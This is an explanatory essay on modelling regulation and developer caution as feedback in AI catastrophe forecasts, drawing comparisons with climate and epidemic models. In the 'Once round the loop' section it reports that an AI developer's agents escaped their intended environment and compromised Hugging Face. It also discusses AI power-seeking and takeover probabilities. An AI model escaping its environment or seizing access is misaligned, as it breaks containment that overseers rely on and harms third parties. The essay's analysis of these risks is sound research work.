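# Modeling Regulation and Caution as Responses to Perceived AI Risk in Quantitative Forecasts

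## How a forecast can let society react to danger

A quantitative forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm above a stated size by a stated date. Forecasts differ considerably in what they count as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts and practiced forecasters, it is the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a much lower threshold, at harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe.

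*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating risk in two steps. The modeler first maps the causal paths from a source of danger to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. Many of these paths take years, which gives people time to act. A legislature may pass a law after an accident, or a company may hold back a model that did something alarming in a test. Every forecaster therefore assumes something about how people will behave as the danger becomes visible, even if only that they will do nothing.

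### Who can respond, and with what

Legislators write statutes and regulators enforce them. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, decide what to train and when to release it. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to these groups and far less to the users and members of the public they judged most exposed.

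Some responses mainly produce information. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results along with their plans for reducing them. New York's RAISE Act adds a duty to report critical safety incidents. Rules like these may change what people know about the danger without reducing it, at least at first.

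Other responses act on development directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group of forecasters, describes four:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research (70% and 25% in the example);
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate AI research;
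- a cap on the risk that each company may run per month, with outside assessors to estimate it.

Developers can also make voluntary safety commitments. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model of competing labs, the audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but the labs race at the same pace because each still gains as much from going faster. A modeler who recorded only whether regulation exists would miss this difference between the accord's effects on safety effort and on speed.

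### The terms of the model

The *hazard* is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. Gan's study of risk ceilings uses months instead of years and gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month.

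*Actual danger* is the hazard itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it, while *perceived danger* is the hazard as decision-makers judge it from incidents, tests and argument. Legislatures can respond only to perceived danger, which can change while the technology stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Argument alone produced this shift, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI-caused extinction, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public.

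A *trigger* is the observable quantity that sets off a response in a model, such as an incident or a test score. A *response function* is the rule that gives the amount of regulation or caution for each level of perceived danger. Policy proposals sometimes contain both. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, incentives would push it to move resources elsewhere, for instance into new applications of AI. This response function is a step function, with reallocation only above the threshold.

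How much good the response does also depends on its lag and its effectiveness. The *lag* is the time between a rise in perceived danger and the response taking effect. It varies by response. The AI Futures Project judges that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup time, but that the monthly risk cap would need more preparation. *Effectiveness* is the share of the hazard that a full-strength response would remove. In an illustrative case from the same proposal, a full-speed race to very powerful AI carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and a regime of risk caps reduces this to about 40%. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, so the regime's effectiveness is about 0.63 if it counts as full strength.

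### Once round the loop

Suppose developers train a more capable model and the actual danger rises with it. Nobody can see this at first, but then signs appear. In one 2026 case, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. People have to interpret such signs, and arguments shape their interpretation as much as the events do. For example, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had set out the growing dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

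The next step in the loop is action, such as OpenAI's pause of parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. Such a pause may delay the next model or leave more time for safety work, and either effect changes the following year's hazard. That hazard produces the next set of signs, and the loop starts again. The hardest part to quantify is how much danger the action removes. As Gan notes in the study of risk ceilings, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

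The feedback loop can also fail if a dangerous model shows no warning signs, or if people dismiss them. Officials may accept that the danger is real and still decline to act. For example, Axios reported that the Trump administration saw a slowdown as a threat too, because it believed China would not pause.

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the more obvious the danger from AI is, the smaller the risk may be, since nobody would want to finish a machine that was clearly going to destroy them. But he doubted that this would protect people as well as one might hope. States built nuclear arsenals knowing what the weapons could do, because the threat of mutual destruction served their strategy. The evidence about AI will also probably stay ambiguous. If some developers put the chance of disaster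 at 50% and others at 2%, those at 2% are the most likely to go ahead. A modeler who follows Ord here would base the response to danger on the least worried developer's estimate of the risk, which may be far below the average.

Some standard tools handle loops poorly. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, cannot contain a circle of arrows in its ordinary form. Jackson and colleagues identify this as a limit on its use for systems that interact over time. The usual remedy is to give each period its own copy of every variable. This year's danger then affects next year's response, which affects next year's danger, and the arrows form no circle because none points backward in time.

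### Fixed policy and responsive policy

A forecaster can leave out the feedback loop by using *fixed policy*, or exogenous policy, which the modeler sets in advance and nothing inside the model can change. Such a policy may be strict or lax, but a disaster in the second year of the simulation would not change the third year's rules.

A forecast conditional on no response treats policy as fixed, with intervention set at zero. Kestin and Soares asked for such a forecast when they told their audience to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to intervene, but it is a prediction of what will happen only for someone who also expects no intervention.

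Even a forecast that assumes no reaction to danger has to define its baseline, because developers already do some safety work. In the "business as usual" scenario of Saeri and colleagues, governments and organizations keep up their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risk. The same experts also judged a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Policy is fixed in both scenarios, since the experts had to take the efforts as given and were not asked whether rising danger would bring them about.

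*Responsive policy*, or endogenous policy, is policy that the model calculates from what has happened so far in the simulation. The modeler specifies a trigger, a response function, a lag and an effectiveness, and the simulation uses these to set policy each year. This is closer to how governments behave, but it adds four assumptions that could be wrong.

### A five-year example

A small example makes the difference visible. Its numbers are pure invention: they describe no real system, and no expert supplied them.

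Let the untreated hazard h, the hazard without any additional response, be 1% in the first year and double every year, so that it reaches 16% in the fifth. Let r be the strength of the response, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full strength), and let the effectiveness e be 0.8. The hazard that remains in any year is

h × (1 − e × r)

The response removes 80% of the hazard at full strength (r = 1). At r = 0.25, it removes 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%.

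To get from yearly hazards to a five-year total, one multiplies the chances of coming through each year safely and subtracts the result from 1. With no response this gives

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84) = 1 − 0.720 = 28.0%

With r fixed at 0.25 in every year, each hazard shrinks by a fifth:

1 − (0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968 × 0.936 × 0.872) = 1 − 0.771 = 22.9%

| Year | Hazard, no response | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Hazard, r = 0.25 | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
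|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 4% | 93.1% | 3.2% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 85.7% | 6.4% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 16% | 72.0% | 12.8% | 77.1% |

The total risk is less than 31%, the sum of the five untreated yearly hazards, because a catastrophe can occur in the fifth year only if the first four were safe. A response that cuts every year's hazard by 20% cuts the total by only about 18%, because a world that avoids catastrophe in an early year still faces the hazards of later years.

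The danger is also concentrated in the last two years, which account for about three quarters of the 28.0 percentage points, with 13.7 from the fifth year alone. The fixed policy still applies the same quarter-strength response in the first year, when the hazard is 1%, as in the fifth, when it is 16%. Real governments would probably do less at the start and more at the end. A responsive rule allows for that if the lag is short enough for the stronger response to arrive before the fifth year ends.

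Two forecasters could agree on every figure in the untreated column and still publish 28.0% and 22.9%. A third, confident of a full-strength response from the first year on, would publish 6.1%. All three hold the same view of the technology and differ only about how people will respond to it. Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap within a single expert panel, which put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the forecasters made their own assumptions about the response. They disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity, and some of them expected warning events to bring protective mandates before the toll got that high. Part of their disagreement was therefore about governments, though a reader who saw only the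 probabilities could easily think it was all about AI.

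## Finding the response assumption in an existing AI forecast

Few forecasters publish a response function. The assumption about human reaction usually sits in a footnote, in the choice of inputs or in one step of an argument. A reader can look for it in this order:

1. Read the sentence that gives the headline number, along with its footnotes and definitions, for words such as "assuming" or "conditional on".
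2. List the quantities that a government or developer could change, such as computing power, research staff and release dates. For each one, check whether the model calculates it or the modeler supplies it.
3. Look for a step at which people notice the danger and correct it.
4. Compare the model's output with the number the forecaster finally published, and read the reasons for any gap.

A forecaster may leave the response out, give it a single probability, adjust for it by hand, or build it into the model.

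### Left out

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, predicts when AI will take over AI research. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the best human researchers. In the third, it improves itself without them and may reach superintelligence. The model's only feedback loop is technical, with better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Its published description has no variable for danger or regulation, and nothing that happens in a run can prompt a government to act. The forecasters do allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for reasons such as chip production, investment, energy and recruitment.

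The inputs are easier to see in a smaller model from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, S′ is its rate of growth, L is human labor, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.5 each of those gets twice the labor. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that reaches one half when C × S equals E. The other letters are constants. The equations calculate S and f, but not L or C. METR supplies L as a series of figures over time. A law that restricted computing power could affect the result only if someone lowered C before running the model.

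*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added an even simpler method to the AI Futures forecasts, which extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and that uplift minus 1 would double every five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If a new rule took effect after a year and made each later doubling take ten months, the milestone would be about 30 months away. Anyone who relies on the 21-month figure is assuming that no such rule takes effect.

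For months it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's published dates allowed for a slowdown caused by regulation. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described the project's final forecasts as about "what will happen in the world", which would include any government slowdown. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, but readers couldn't tell from the dates how much room they left for regulation. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained that their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but that they had hardly thought about the matter and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They made all later forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more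 informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urged an industry-wide pause. The prediction is consistent with this advice because it applies only if the industry doesn't pause. If regulation delayed the technology by twenty years, the forecast could miss the arrival date by that much and still be right about when the technology would have arrived without a slowdown.

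Other people can add a policy to the forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a compulsory wait before companies use a new AI model for their own research. This policy is still fixed, since the wait stays the same however dangerous the simulated AI becomes.

### One probability

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

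| Premise, in brief | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at powerful tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
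| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise contains most of the human response. Its 40% probability implies a 60% chance that people contain the problem or that it stops growing for some other reason. The final figure is proportional to this probability, so changing it to 20% would give a total of 2.6%, and changing it to 80% would give 10.3%. Some caution also affects earlier premises. For example, a developer that refuses to release a suspect system makes the fourth premise less likely.

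The 40% averages over two very different situations. The trillion dollars of damage might come years before an attempted takeover, with time for new laws, or it might be part of the takeover itself. Nothing in the argument links this fifth probability to incidents, so after a serious incident next year, someone using the argument would have to estimate it again from scratch.

Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The new total doesn't show what changed. Doubling the fifth probability could produce it, as could smaller increases in several of the others.

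### Adjusted by hand

Forecasters often take a model's output as a starting point and shift it by judgment. The AI Futures authors publish their reasons, which makes it possible to check whether policy is among them. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of useful training data. The adjustments that Lifland and colleagues described in August 2026 were similar:

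- Lifland again chose later dates for those two reasons. For the period after coding is automated, however, Lifland expected faster progress than the model did, because AI could also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.
- Kokotajlo moved the Automated Coder forecast one month earlier, based on a comparison of real progress with the group's 2025 scenario, AI 2027.
- Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The reasons included rough input data and unknown factors. Halstead also set a minimum of six months for the next stage in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has bottlenecks that the model omits.

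The list doesn't include policy. The closest item is Halstead's suggestion that alignment problems, where AI doesn't do what its developers intend, could hold back coding automation. But these problems would slow progress even if nobody worried about catastrophe, because an AI that follows instructions badly is less useful to an engineer.

An allowance for unknown factors is harder to classify because it could cover government action, unless the forecast's condition rules that out, as the August condition does. A reader who added a delay for regulation to the earlier forecasts might have counted the same delay twice.

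Even when a forecaster says that an adjustment is for policy, its size reveals little about the response they assumed. Suppose someone lowers the 28.0% in the five-year example to 20% because governments will probably act. That figure fits a response of r = 0.39 in every year, but it fits about equally well with no response for three years and r = 0.5 in the last two. If the third year ended without any regulation, that would contradict the first assumption but not the second.

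### Built in

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for collaborative research projects, built a model in which policy responds to what AI does. The model uses system dynamics, which represents a system as stocks that accumulate and flows that fill or drain them. Users can change the parameters and see how the variables change over simulated time.

The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These affect "perception", which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception affects "response", where public concern and activism create pressure for domestic and international regulation, and industry resists it. Regulation then limits capability growth in the "reality" layer.

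The team concluded that pressure for regulation weakens or arrives late at every step along this path. Overreaction could partly offset this, for instance if the public sees an incident as a sign of worse to come. Industry influence can also reinforce itself, because faster development makes the economy more dependent on AI, which funds lobbying against a pause and lets development speed up further.

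To keep the mathematics simple, the team put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can. Many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that level, which limits its use for forecasting catastrophe, since much of the danger may lie near or beyond it. It is also unclear how anyone would measure regulation as, say, 0.4 and compare the model with real events.

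Continuous scales also make the model smooth out events. Real incidents come at irregular intervals, but the model's "incident rate" is closer to an average amount of harm. In the five-year example, suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident by the end of the third year, and that an incident brings a full-strength response in the fourth and fifth years. The five-year risk is then 11.3% with the incident and 28.0% without it, for an average of 19.7%. A smoothed model would instead apply a half-strength response in every run and give 19.8%, which is almost the same average but doesn't show how much the risk depends on whether the incident happens.

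Smoothing causes a larger error if governments act only above a threshold. If the smoothed incident level were 0.5 and the threshold 0.6, the model would produce no response and the risk would be 28.0%, even though half of the possible futures contained an incident large enough to trigger a response.

A common objection to system dynamics is that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The team replied that building the model had the opposite effect, because making vague beliefs exact enough to calculate with revealed assumptions they hadn't noticed and more things they didn't know. This is a good defense of the exercise for the people who build the model, but it is less help to someone who sees only the finished graphs. The team treats the simulation output mainly as a consistency check, and when a result looked implausible they reconsidered the logic behind it. A plausible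 graph therefore partly reflects what they already expected, and gives little independent support for those expectations.

The team hasn't yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters across reasonable ranges to see which results hold up, so it is still unknown how much the full model's results depend on the team's guesses. They cited a lack of time and the limits of their software. They did test a much smaller companion model, in which a limit stops runaway growth only if it tightens fast enough.

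### Questions to put to any forecast

**What does the forecaster hold fixed, and for whom?** The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five narratives for policymakers, leaves out UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against each scenario. The exclusion covers only that government, so a reader still has to check what each narrative assumes about other countries and about developers.

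**What triggers a change in behavior?** A forecast can use test scores or incidents without modeling how anyone reacts to them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) links AI test scores to the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. This could support a claim such as "if a model scores above a certain level, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, with 90% confidence." The score would count as a trigger only if it also changed what defenders, developers or regulators did in the forecast. The numbers come partly from experts, who may already have assumed that defenders would adapt, so it matters what the experts were asked to assume.

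**Is the headline number conditional?** If it assumes no response, a reader who wants an overall probability needs two more figures: the chance that no response comes, and the risk if one does. Let N stand for no response:

P(catastrophe) = P(N) × P(catastrophe given N) + (1 − P(N)) × P(catastrophe given a response)

In the five-year example, the risk is 28.0% with no response and 22.9% with a quarter-strength response throughout. A reader who assigns a 30% chance to no response and a 70% chance to the quarter-strength response gets a risk of 0.3 × 28.0% + 0.7 × 22.9% = 24.4%. A forecast that assumes no response gives only the 28.0%, so the reader has to estimate the 22.9% and the 30%.

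## Choosing between fixed and responsive policy: evidence from climate and epidemic models

Climate scientists and epidemiologists had to decide whether to model policy as fixed or responsive before AI forecasters did. Some have run the same model both ways, and epidemiologists have been able to check the results against what happened.

### Why most climate models use fixed policy

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends on policy. Most climate modelers use fixed policy. Instead of predicting it, they take emissions from a standard set of pathways, such as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which attach emissions figures to storylines about economic and social development. *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) lists five of these pathways, all starting at 40 to 45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020. By 2100 the highest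 has risen to 126 billion tonnes a year, while the lowest has fallen to −14 billion, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they release.

Integrated assessment models combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy, and researchers mostly use them to compare the cost-effectiveness of policies. *Feasible Climate Policies in a Democracy with a Climate-Denying Party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) points out that these models ignore social and political processes. A modeler can therefore impose a steep carbon tax for eighty years without simulating any opposition from voters.

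Fixing policy in advance is often the right design. A minister comparing two carbon taxes wants to know what each would do, and a prediction of the minister's own choice would not help. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in epidemiology, between forecasts of "what will happen" and projections of "what would happen if" certain conditions held. The hub collected projections from several teams, usually for four scenarios at a time, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less contagious variant.

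Fixed scenarios also make errors easier to trace. Howerton and colleagues could check whether a scenario's assumptions matched what happened, then judge the models only on the weeks when they did. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them inaccurate. Modeling political reactions would not have prevented that failure, because the inaccurate assumptions were about the virus.

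Fixed scenarios come without probabilities, which *How to model society's response to climate change* (Moore, 2022) describes as a problem for people who have to prepare for the effects of warming. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how likely each pathway is.

Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation*, suggest why the probabilities are missing. An earlier set of 40 emissions scenarios, used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), came with a statement that nobody could assign likelihoods to them. Koundouri and colleagues think the difficulty may have been modeling how decision-makers would react to the scenarios. Suppose experts give each scenario a probability of 1/40. If the scenario with heavy fossil fuel use alarms a decision-maker, who then switches the country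 to renewable energy, that scenario's probability falls below 1/40.

In the five-year example, too, publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a forecaster publishes 28.0%, the risk with no response, and governments then respond every year at a strength of twice the published probability, or r = 0.56. The risk falls to 16.2%. If the forecaster publishes 16.2% instead, governments respond at only r = 0.32 and the risk is 21.3%. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 19.8%, and the forecaster needs a response function to find it.

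Uncertainty about future technology was probably an obstacle for the IPCC's scenario writers, in addition to political reactions. Emissions depend on technology, which is hard to forecast even if policy is known.

### A climate model in which people react

The 2018 Climate Social Model replaces the fixed pathway with a feedback loop. It takes the global temperature from C-ROADS, an existing climate simulator, and draws a random number of extreme events for each year, with more on average in a warmer world. People notice these events only if there are more of them than in recent years, and they gradually forget them. The events they remember affect how dangerous they think climate change is. This perceived risk, social norms, and people's sense of whether they can change their behavior together raise or lower emissions. C-ROADS then uses the new emissions to calculate the next temperature.

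The modelers didn't know how strongly people would react, so they ran 766,656 simulations with different settings. C-ROADS alone projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. Adding the social model produced a range of 3.4 to 6.2 °C.

Much of this range came from the shape of the response, and the modelers tried three. With a logistic curve, people react strongly to the first few extra events and then their reaction levels off. This produced the full range of 3.4 to 6.2 °C. A straight line produced 3.4 to 5.9 °C. With a cubic curve, people react little until events become frequent, and the results stayed closer to the baseline, at 3.6 to 5.2 °C.

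Whether the changes lasted mattered even more. When people made only easily reversible changes, such as turning down a thermostat, warming was between 4.8 and 5.0 °C whatever the shape of the response. The large effects appeared only when changes accumulated from year to year, as they do when people insulate homes or governments change regulations.

Some simulations ended hotter than the 4.9 °C baseline. In the hottest group, people felt able to change their behavior but social norms favored higher emissions, so they emitted more. A modeler who assumes that a response can only reduce the danger would miss these cases.

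The 2.8 °C range from behavior was close to the 3.5 °C range from varying the physics, and the modelers concluded that both kinds of uncertainty deserve similar effort. But the two ranges aren't quite comparable. The behavioral range includes every combination of settings the modelers tried, likely or not, while the physical range covers only the values the IPCC considered likely for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

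Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, criticized the Climate Social Model on different grounds. People in that model never learn from one another, and norms stay the same even if most of the population changes its mind. In their own model, people copy others who seem to be better off, and norms favor whatever the majority does. Peak warming was 2.2 °C when people learned from each other very quickly and 3.5 °C when learning took about a generation. Strong norms delayed action for decades because the majority started out doing nothing. Warming was also much higher if people reacted only to the current temperature instead of projecting the recent trend forward.

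### Fitting the response to history

These ranges show what could happen, but not how likely it is. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, used historical data to narrow down their model's settings. The model contains eight feedbacks. For example, people tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, a new law can signal that an attitude is widely shared, and clean technology gets cheaper as more of it is built. An early climate policy can also create an industry that lobbies for more such policies, or provoke an existing industry to oppose them.

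They tested the model with a hindcast, which compares a model's output for past years with what happened. They ran the opinion and policy parts 20,000 times with different settings, starting each run in 2013, and gave more weight to the settings that best matched polls and carbon prices in nine rich countries up to 2020. A second exercise used an estimate that Sweden's carbon price had reduced emissions by 12.5% in 2005.

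In the data, people moved slowly between supporting and opposing climate policy, and their own experience of the climate seemed to have little effect. The data were much less informative about politics. They contained some sign that governments favor the status quo, but otherwise left the policy settings largely open. The Swedish data contained no information about how long emissions cuts last. Moore and colleagues had no hindcast for 11 further settings and drew nearly all of those values evenly from a plausible range.

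They then ran the model 100,000 times to the end of the century and sorted the results into five clusters.

| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual settings |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy as in the modal path, but weak technology |
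| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and governments change slowly |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Divided public, with little policy until after 2080 |

All five clusters are cooler than the 3.9 °C the model gives without climate policy, so a forecast that assumed no policy response would have been too high in every cluster. The first and third clusters have the same policy but differ by 0.7 °C because the policy achieves less in one than in the other, so a forecaster could predict the politics perfectly and still be badly wrong about the policy's effectiveness.

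The 48.4% depends on all the settings that the data left open, and a different choice of plausible ranges would change it, so it is not a well-founded probability. Moore and colleagues checked the model by leaving out one year at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for opinion. But every missing year was next to a year included in the data, which makes this test much easier than predicting the 2080s. Moore acknowledges that the long-run data needed for a proper calibration don't exist.

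### When voters react to the policy

People respond to the harm a policy causes as well as to the danger it addresses. Di Benedetto and colleagues added elections to an integrated assessment model in which a green party imposes a high carbon tax and its opponent abolishes it. Warming reached 1.8 °C when the green party was always in power and 3 °C when a coin toss decided each election. It was highest, at 3.5 °C, when voters judged the parties on unemployment and warming. The tax initially raised unemployment to 17.6%, compared with 4.4% without it, and voters punished the green party for the increase.

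The 1.8 °C figure correctly describes what the tax would do if it stayed in force, but it is far too optimistic as a prediction because the tax undermines its own support. A narrower tax combined with a ban on new fossil fuel plants survived elections better. Di Benedetto and colleagues were exploring how such a system behaves and didn't intend the temperatures as precise predictions, but the order of the results shows that the response to a policy can weaken it.

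More recent models show how easily a modeler's assumption about how people respond can determine the result. Satheesh Kumar, Bauch and Anand (2025), in *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model*, assumed that people become less likely to believe climate-denying rumors as temperatures rise, so warming can only weaken the rumors in their model. Moore and colleagues allowed for the opposite effect, with opponents of climate policy treating cold spells as proof that they were right.

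Wyse and colleagues set emissions each year by averaging the best and worst standard pathways, weighted by public support for climate action. They chose most of their settings so that opinion would tip toward action in about half the simulations. That 50% is therefore an input, and they stress that their results are qualitative. *When Simple is Enough* (2025) supports modeling a public with only two opinions instead of a full spectrum. This helps keep a model small, but agreement between the two simulated publics is weak evidence that either resembles a real one.

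### Do responsive models forecast better?

Epidemiologists could check their COVID-19 forecasts within weeks, whereas climate modelers will wait decades to check their projections. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021. Models that fitted curves to past data did well on short-range forecasts, but models that simulated how the disease spreads were more accurate more than four or five weeks ahead.

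Only one of the models clearly made policy respond to the epidemic, switching restrictions on or off in its main scenario when projected deaths crossed 8 per million people per day. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death and rises again as the risk recedes. Their model ranked second among all the models at horizons beyond five weeks, but it was less accurate than most of the others when they removed this response.

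People's response to risk also explains why a very crude forecast, that deaths would stay at their current level, beat many of the sophisticated models. When deaths rose, people became careful and infections fell, then they relaxed and infections rose again. This kept each infected person passing the virus to about one other on average, so the number of cases tended not to keep rising or falling.

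This is the best evidence that modeling the response improves a forecast, but Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the event and acknowledge that hindsight may have helped them. Their analysis also ends before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the course of the epidemic. Later results are more mixed. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared a behavioral model with a standard one in four states. The behavioral model was generally better over the short to medium term, but in one comparison the standard model was slightly more accurate 90 days ahead.

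Leaving out the response can also distort the estimate of the underlying danger. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted models with and without a behavioral response to deaths in 20 US locations in early 2020. The behavioral models fitted better in at least 18 of them. The standard model underestimated how contagious the virus was in all 20, because it attributed the effect of people's caution to the virus itself. It also overestimated how many people would eventually be infected, typically by about 3 percentage points, because it did not allow for people becoming more careful.

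AI forecasters could make the first of these mistakes. If developers' caution has kept serious incidents rare, a forecaster who ignores that caution will conclude that the technology is safer than it is. Their forecast of serious incidents would be too low if competition made developers less cautious.

Estimating how people respond to risk is difficult even with good data. Hong and colleagues tested their method on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true incentives for people to take precautions. In two of the six scenarios, the estimated incentives were far from the true ones, although the model fitted the infection data as closely as in the other four. In both, the incentives were too weak to keep people taking precautions. When people take few precautions, the data may contain little information about what would make them take more.

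### How well the comparison carries over to AI

In an epidemic, early deaths make people careful enough to prevent some later ones. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to respond once the harm begins, so any useful response has to start earlier, after a warning such as a near miss or an alarming test result.

In the five-year example, if each year's response is five times the previous year's untreated hazard, r rises from 0 in the first year to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and finally 0.4, and the five-year risk is 22.3%. A fixed policy with the same average strength, r = 0.15, gives 25.0%, because too much of the reduction comes in the early, safer years. If governments react only to a catastrophe, the risk is 28.0%, exactly as if the model had no response. A forecaster who copied the epidemic models and made deaths the trigger would also get 28.0%, but that result would not show how governments react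 to warnings.

Climate and AI also differ in speed, which affects how much a late response can achieve. In the delayed recognition cluster of Moore and colleagues, climate policy strengthens only gradually after 2040, and warming is still 0.8 °C lower than with no policy. In the five-year example, a response that lags by five years achieves nothing. But cutting emissions requires changes by billions of people, while the few frontier developers could slow down much faster than an economy can replace its power stations.

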